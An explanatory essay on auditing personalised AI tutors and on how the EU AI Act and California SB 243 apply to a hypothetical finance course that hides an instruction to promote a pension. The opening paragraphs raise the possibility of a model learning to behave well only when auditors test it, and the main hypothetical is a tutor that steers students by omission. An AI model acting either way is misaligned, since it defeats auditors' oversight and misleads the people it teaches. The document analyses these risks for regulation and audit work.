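Private memory makes chatbots harder to audit. An auditor who tests a chatbot with an invented student, described in a paragraph, can't reproduce what it may have stored from a year of conversations with a real one, so the test will miss any slant that depends on those memories. One-off content is also hard to audit, because the lesson a student read last month may exist only in her account. Asking the chatbot for it again produces a different lesson, perhaps from a newer model.

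A company might also recognise the auditor's new accounts and treat them better, and a model might learn to do so without anyone intending it. The European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act mention a system that behaves well only during evaluation. A thorough audit would therefore need the company's records of past instructions to the model and of conversations that users agree to share. The auditor could also test whether the slant disappears when she removes the instructions, which would be much better evidence of its cause than any comparison of profiles.

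### The EU's ban on manipulative techniques

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act has banned harmful manipulation by AI since February 2025. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, the ban applies only when four conditions are all met, with a plausible causal link between them. The guidelines are not binding, as Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices*, but they are the best indication of how authorities will read the law.

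Suppose the finance course operates in the EU and has a hidden instruction to promote the company's pension in every lesson on saving. Every sentence is true, but the lessons don't mention that the student should pay off her credit card first.

**Supplying or using an AI system.** This condition is easy to meet. It covers companies that put AI systems on the market and those that use them professionally, so it could apply to both the model's developer and the company selling the course.

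The hidden instruction would be strong evidence of a **subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique**. The European Commission gives personalised messages that exploit a person's vulnerabilities as an example of manipulation. Arguing that its statements were true would not be a safe defence for the company, because the Commission's guidelines cover misleading as well as false information, and they cite a consumer-law ruling that accurate information can mislead through its presentation.

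The case would be weaker without an instruction. The ban can apply to techniques that a model learned in training without anyone intending it, but not to incidental manipulation if the provider took suitable precautions. It usually won't cover honest mistakes either, although the Commission is less lenient about them in areas it considers sensitive, including education.

**Material distortion of behaviour.** The technique must have the aim or the effect of appreciably impairing someone's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide differently. Either a clear aim or a likely effect is enough, without proof of the other. The distortion must be substantial, so the barely detectable shift in the eight-week experiment would probably not qualify. Even a larger average effect wouldn't show that this particular student would otherwise have paid off her card. Authorities may consider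 the likely effect on an average person or, if the manipulation is highly personalised, on a specific person. An audit showing the slant and an experiment measuring its effects would together be useful evidence in either case.

The case would most likely fail on the requirement of significant harm. If the pension grows by 5% a year, putting $200 a month into it instead of paying down a card at 22% costs her about $190 in the first year, ignoring any tax relief. If 100,000 students did the same, they would lose about $19 million together. The guidelines treat the number of people affected as relevant, but they also require the effect on individuals to be material and significant in each case. A company that causes many people a small loss each may therefore stay within Article 5. Article 5 would be even harder to apply to a slanted history course, since it is unclear what significant harm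 a lopsided view of a past election does to a pupil.

A separate ban covers exploiting people who are vulnerable because of their age, disability, or social or economic situation. It could protect children, but it has the same harm threshold.

*Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, concludes that the threshold for these bans is high and partly subjective. Another post in the series noted that a year after the bans took effect, no authority had announced any enforcement action. The lack of announced enforcement isn't evidence that companies comply, because covert steering is hard to detect and several national authorities share the job of looking for it.

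Ordinary consumer law may be more useful against the slanted course. It also forbids misleading commercial practices and, as the European Commission points out, doesn't require significant harm. An authority would only need to show that the practice was likely to change an average consumer's decision to buy. This law applies when the company sells pensions, but not when it wants to change a student's politics.

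### Transparency duties and AI in schools

Article 50 of the AI Act covers disclosure, and most of it has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers must ensure that people know when they are talking to an AI. They must also mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can read. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains that systems on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking rule.

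The company behind the slanted course could satisfy both duties by saying that the tutor is an AI and marking its text. Neither duty would require the company to reveal the tutor's instructions or its own interest in selling pensions, although revealing the instructions halved persuasion in the British experiment. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest borrowing from the EU's rules on political advertising, which require advertisers to name the sponsor and explain how they used personal data for targeting. Those rules don't govern chatbots. The researchers add that such disclosures should be binding and open to audit, because a company that wants to mislead its users could also misstate its purpose.

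The AI Act places stricter duties on uses it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *AI Act*, high-risk uses in education include systems that may determine access to education or the course of someone's professional life, such as exam scoring. The Act's list also covers evaluating learning outcomes at educational institutions, even when the results only steer what a student learns next. Software like the Taipei course's problem selector would probably count as high-risk in a European school, though a finance course that an adult buys for herself probably wouldn't.

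The EU has delayed these protections for schools. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July 2026. A table by the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL shows that the law moved the start of the duties for high-risk systems in education from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. These duties include a system for managing risks, which might lead a developer to look for slants before pupils see them. Until then, an AI tutor in a European school has to comply with the bans and the disclosure rules, but the Act doesn't require anyone to check its lessons for omissions.

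### California's narrower rule

California's Senate Bill 243, enacted in 2025, regulates companion chatbots, which people use for social contact. Operators must tell users that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person might take it for a human. They must also remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, that they are talking to an AI and should take a break. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

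This law is much easier to enforce than Article 5 because enforcers only have to check whether the notice appeared. They don't have to prove manipulation or reconstruct what a user would otherwise have decided. But Ibrahim and colleagues, who cite the bill, found that a banner stating only that the chatbot was an AI had no detectable effect on how people saw the chatbot or how much it influenced them. The notice may still help a lonely teenager remember that they aren't talking to a person. It offers little protection against slanted content, and the law wouldn't normally cover an AI finance tutor.

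### The objection from speech and teaching

Rules against persuasion could burden people who have good reasons to persuade, such as teachers who try to convince pupils that vaccines work and doctors who try to convince patients to stop smoking. El-Sayed and colleagues point out that many people seek out persuasion, for example from an educational or weight-loss coach. If the law punished every lesson that favoured a conclusion, cautious companies might make their AI tutors give equal time to bad arguments. Someone would also have to decide what a fair lesson must include, and it would be worrying if a government decided this for contested subjects.

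The EU's ban leaves room for such persuasion. The European Commission says authorities should interpret the prohibitions narrowly, because violations interfere the most with other people's freedoms and carry the highest fines. It also says the ban doesn't cover lawful persuasion, which is open about its aims and relies on accurate information. In one of its examples, a language course may use subliminal techniques to help people learn faster if it does so openly and they freely consent. The harm threshold that would let the slanted finance course escape the ban also protects a passionate history teacher's chatbot, so lowering it to catch the course would also reduce the chatbot's protection.

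Disclosure is a lighter burden because it doesn't restrict what anyone may argue, but it also hurts honest speakers. In the British experiment, people who saw the instructions found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in each of the United States and Britain to judge descriptions of campaign outreach. Respondents rated openly persuasive outreach as less acceptable than informational outreach, and outreach by AI as less acceptable than outreach by people. A vaccination campaign that discloses its aim could therefore lose support to a rival that hides its own, unless someone enforces disclosure on both.

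For a personalised course, a reasonable compromise would be to require companies to disclose commercial and political interests and any instruction to favour a conclusion, but not every teaching choice. A maths tutor would have almost nothing to disclose, while the pension seller would have to tell the student about its instruction before she decided where to put her $200.
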